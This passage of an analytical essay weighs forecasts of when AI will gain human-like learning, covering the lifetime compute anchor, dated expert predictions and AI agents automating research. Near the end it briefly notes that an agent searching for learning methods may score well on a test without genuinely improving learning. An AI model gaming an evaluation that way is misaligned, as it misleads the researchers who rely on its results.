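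Counting effort also assumes that a day of work contributes the same amount no matter who does it or when, but a hundred groups trying the same idea don't search a hundred times as widely as one. The formula also puts no limit on how hard the problem might be, so, like Laplace's rule, it makes success certain if people keep trying long enough. It is mainly useful for showing that forecasters may disagree about dates because they disagree about how much of the search is already over.

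### What a childhood would cost in computing

Another approach is to forecast when an amount of computing comparable to the brain's will be affordable. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used several versions of this approach in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. In the version closest to human-like learning, the "lifetime" estimate, she estimated what training would cost if a machine needed about as much computing to learn as a person's brain performs while the person grows up.

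Byrnes sets out the calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). Cotra took 10¹⁵ operations a second as a middle estimate for the brain, ten times Moravec's figure, and 30 years as the time it takes to reach adulthood:

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

In 2019, 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $10 million. Her central guess was that a machine would be 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, so she raised the total to 10²⁷ operations, which would have cost $10 billion. She then converted this into a date using forecasts of how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast methods would improve and how much companies would spend.

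Cotra gave this estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast, for two main reasons. First, it implied that a much smaller network than she otherwise expected would be enough, and that the network could learn from tasks only seconds long, while she thought important jobs would probably require practice on much longer tasks. Second, it implied a substantial chance that some company could already have trained such a system for less than the cost of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, which used about 10²³ operations. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had done it.

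Byrnes responds to the second reason by saying that nobody can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. He also thinks a brain-like method would behave differently from today's networks, so the amount of data they need doesn't show how much it would need. He objects to the factor of 1,000 as well. Cotra based it partly on comparisons between machines and living things, which typically show that machines use more energy. But the figure of 10¹⁵ is an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate a brain. Byrnes estimates that a computer running at that speed would use about 200 kilowatts, against the brain's 20 watts, so the figure already includes the machine's inefficiency.

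Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected more broadly in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computing a task needs depends on the method, so biology can't be used to predict when an unknown method will be found. He also argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that matching a computer to the brain on one quantity proves little. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky added that Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988, predicting that the first suitable supercomputers would arrive by 2010.

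Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's report mainly to set rough limits on the date, not to pick one. This is a reasonable defence of the report as a whole. Some of its estimates of the computing needed were very high, and if even that much becomes affordable, one would expect some method to work by then. The defence is weaker for human-like learning, because a brute-force search could succeed without finding a method that learns from little data.

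Developments since 2020 support Yudkowsky on this point. GPT-4's training in 2022 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime. If the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since then, they passed 10²⁷ in 2025, so developers can now meet the lifetime estimate even with her thousandfold penalty. They still don't have a system that learns as people do. Either such learning needs more computing than Cotra allowed, or computing was never the main obstacle. The estimate doesn't show which is true, and it no longer predicts a date because its computing requirement has already been met.

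Byrnes's essay is more useful on what would happen after the discovery. By his account, deep learning took about seven years to get from its first big success in image recognition, in 2012, to a language model with more than a billion parameters, in 2019. Developers of a new method could reuse much of the equipment and expertise, so he guessed that they would need three to six years to build good tools for it. He thought it plausible (a chance above 25%) that getting from understanding the method to transformative AI would take less than ten years. By 2025 he expected it to be faster, and *Foom & Doom 1* puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence at two years or less. Even if AGI depends on the discovery, forecasts of the two could therefore differ by anything from a few weeks to a decade.

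### What researchers now predict

Public forecasts are mostly about AGI, which could arrive without human-like learning if known methods or scale alone are enough. Only a few people have forecast when human-like learning itself might be discovered.

| Person | Date of forecast | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2025 | The type of AI that will replace language models | Probably 5 to 25 years |
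| Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Sutton | Mid-2010s | Enough understanding to build minds that rival people's | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | AGI | Under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2 to 3 years |
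| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |

The first four forecasts are fairly close together and centre somewhere in the 2030s. Their agreement isn't strong evidence, since all four people know one another's arguments and Sutton's estimate is about ten years old. Still, people who think a method is missing mostly don't expect to wait very long for it. Byrnes doubts that anyone will succeed within five years, given researchers' current progress, and sees no good reason to rule out 2050.

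Bouchard is the exception. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) first put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, then revised it to the figure in the table. Bouchard has since written that AGI is "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade".

A record of failure can't justify numbers that small. Laplace's rule would give a chance of 1 in 1,000 over seven years only after about 7,000 years of failed search. Bouchard's figure could follow from the argument that AGI needs several separate discoveries. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 9% chance of being solved within seven years. If even three of them were independent, the chance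 of solving all three in that time would be 0.07%.

But they may not be independent, and Bouchard also writes that the missing knowledge might come soon or take much longer than 100 years. This makes it hard to see how anyone could be confident to one part in several thousand. Someone with no idea whether a problem will take five years or 200 to solve should think there is more than a negligible chance of solving it in the next ten. Such confidence is easier to defend for AGI, which also has to be built after the discoveries, than for the discovery of a data-efficient learning method alone.

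Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead shortened his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years away in October. By these figures, his expected date moved about four years closer in less than a year. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts. Hassabis, however, presents his view as steady. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him saying that DeepMind is "pretty much on track" with Legg's 2010 forecast that AGI would take 20 years.

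These AGI forecasts also bear on learning methods, because Hassabis thinks something is still missing. In January, he said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that AGI would probably take "one or two more big breakthroughs", and that continual learning had "not been cracked yet". If he still believes this, his October date requires both those breakthroughs and a finished system that uses them by 2029. The breakthroughs he listed include continual learning, better memory and long-term planning, but not learning from far less data, and he expects today's large models to remain a key part of AGI. His date is therefore an indirect forecast for continual learning, which is one component of human-like learning.

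*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it odd to expect long-standing problems to be solved so soon. It suggests forecasting continual learning, world models and the other missing abilities separately. This would be an improvement, because people could see which part of an AGI forecast had gone wrong. But the post seems too quick to dismiss Hassabis, since Hassabis knows what his laboratory has working in private. On the other hand, Tom's Guide reports that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the subject seriously.

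Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, agrees with Hassabis's older forecast. Marcus (2026) points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that Hassabis used a demanding definition of AGI in January. It required every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent a new theory in physics or a new style of art. Marcus doesn't expect such a system before 2030.

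Legg uses an easier standard, minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* defines this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To count, it would have to pass a broad set of tests, and then teams with full access to the system would have to look for weak points for months without finding any. Legg expected full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, according to Digg, he raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 from 50% to a provisional 65%.

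Most people can learn a new job, so a system that couldn't would presumably fail Legg's test. But a system might pass without learning the way people do, either by learning from notes in a very long session or by having practised so many kinds of work that little was new to it. So Legg could be right about minimal AGI in 2027 even if Byrnes is right that the brain's method won't be discovered until the 2040s.

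### AI systems as researchers

Forecasts based on past effort will overestimate how long the discovery takes if AI systems start doing much of the research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

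*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved, so the two months aren't perfectly comparable.

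According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the running time of the AI agents OpenAI's researchers use rose to 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's working day, 11 times the earlier figure. If each of those days equalled a day of human research, and every laboratory used agents as heavily, yearly research effort would be 6.7 times as large. With human effort growing 9% a year, the total effort so far would then double in under two years, giving a 50% chance of the discovery by then.

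A survey of 101 of the researchers suggests the agents are worth far less than that. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Each agent-day would then be worth about an eighth of a person's day. At that rate, total effort would double in about five and a half years instead of eight, and the chance of a discovery within ten years would rise from 58% to 70%.

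This is a rough calculation, and agents that double their success rate in seven months will soon exceed an eighth of a person. But computing could limit the benefit. Agents can write code for more experiments than their company has the computing to run, and OpenAI expects this limit to tighten as other obstacles shrink. OpenAI's measure of overall progress has so far changed much less than its use of agents. On its internal version of an index from Epoch AI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 for a period starting in late 2024.

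The calculation also treats all research as equally likely to lead to a new learning method, which is probably its most misleading assumption. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and often make mistakes that people have to correct.

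So far, the agents mostly help refine known methods. OpenAI likewise describes its planned automated researcher as a system that would advance deep learning through iterative improvements. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. A model can speed up AI development without inventing a different kind of learning.

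METR (2026), which tests what AI agents can do, is also concerned that agents in tests of AI research may find good solutions to textbook or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. This might matter less for a new learning method, if the method can first be shown to work on a small problem. An agent that is good at toy problems could propose thousands of learning rules, train a small network with each and measure how much data it needed. Most would fail, but few human researchers have the patience to try so many. These small experiments would still miss a method that works only in a network with broad knowledge.

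The share of the search that agents could take over also depends on how easily they can check a result. A mathematical conjecture specifies exactly what must be proved, and a computer can check each step of the proof, but nobody can state the missing learning principle in advance. Hassabis drew a similar distinction in January, saying that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one.

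However, researchers can specify the goal as a system that reaches a given level of skill with a given amount of data. A program can check whether a system meets that goal, but each check takes a training run, and an agent searching for methods may find a way to do well on the test that doesn't make systems learn faster in general. The search is therefore less suited to automation than theorem proving, but more suited than work whose success takes years to judge.

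Byrnes expects people to find the method with AI as a helpful tool. If AI agents made the search 1.7 times as fast from 2025 onwards and never improved beyond that, his range of 5 to 25 years would shrink to 3 to 15, or roughly 2028 to 2040.
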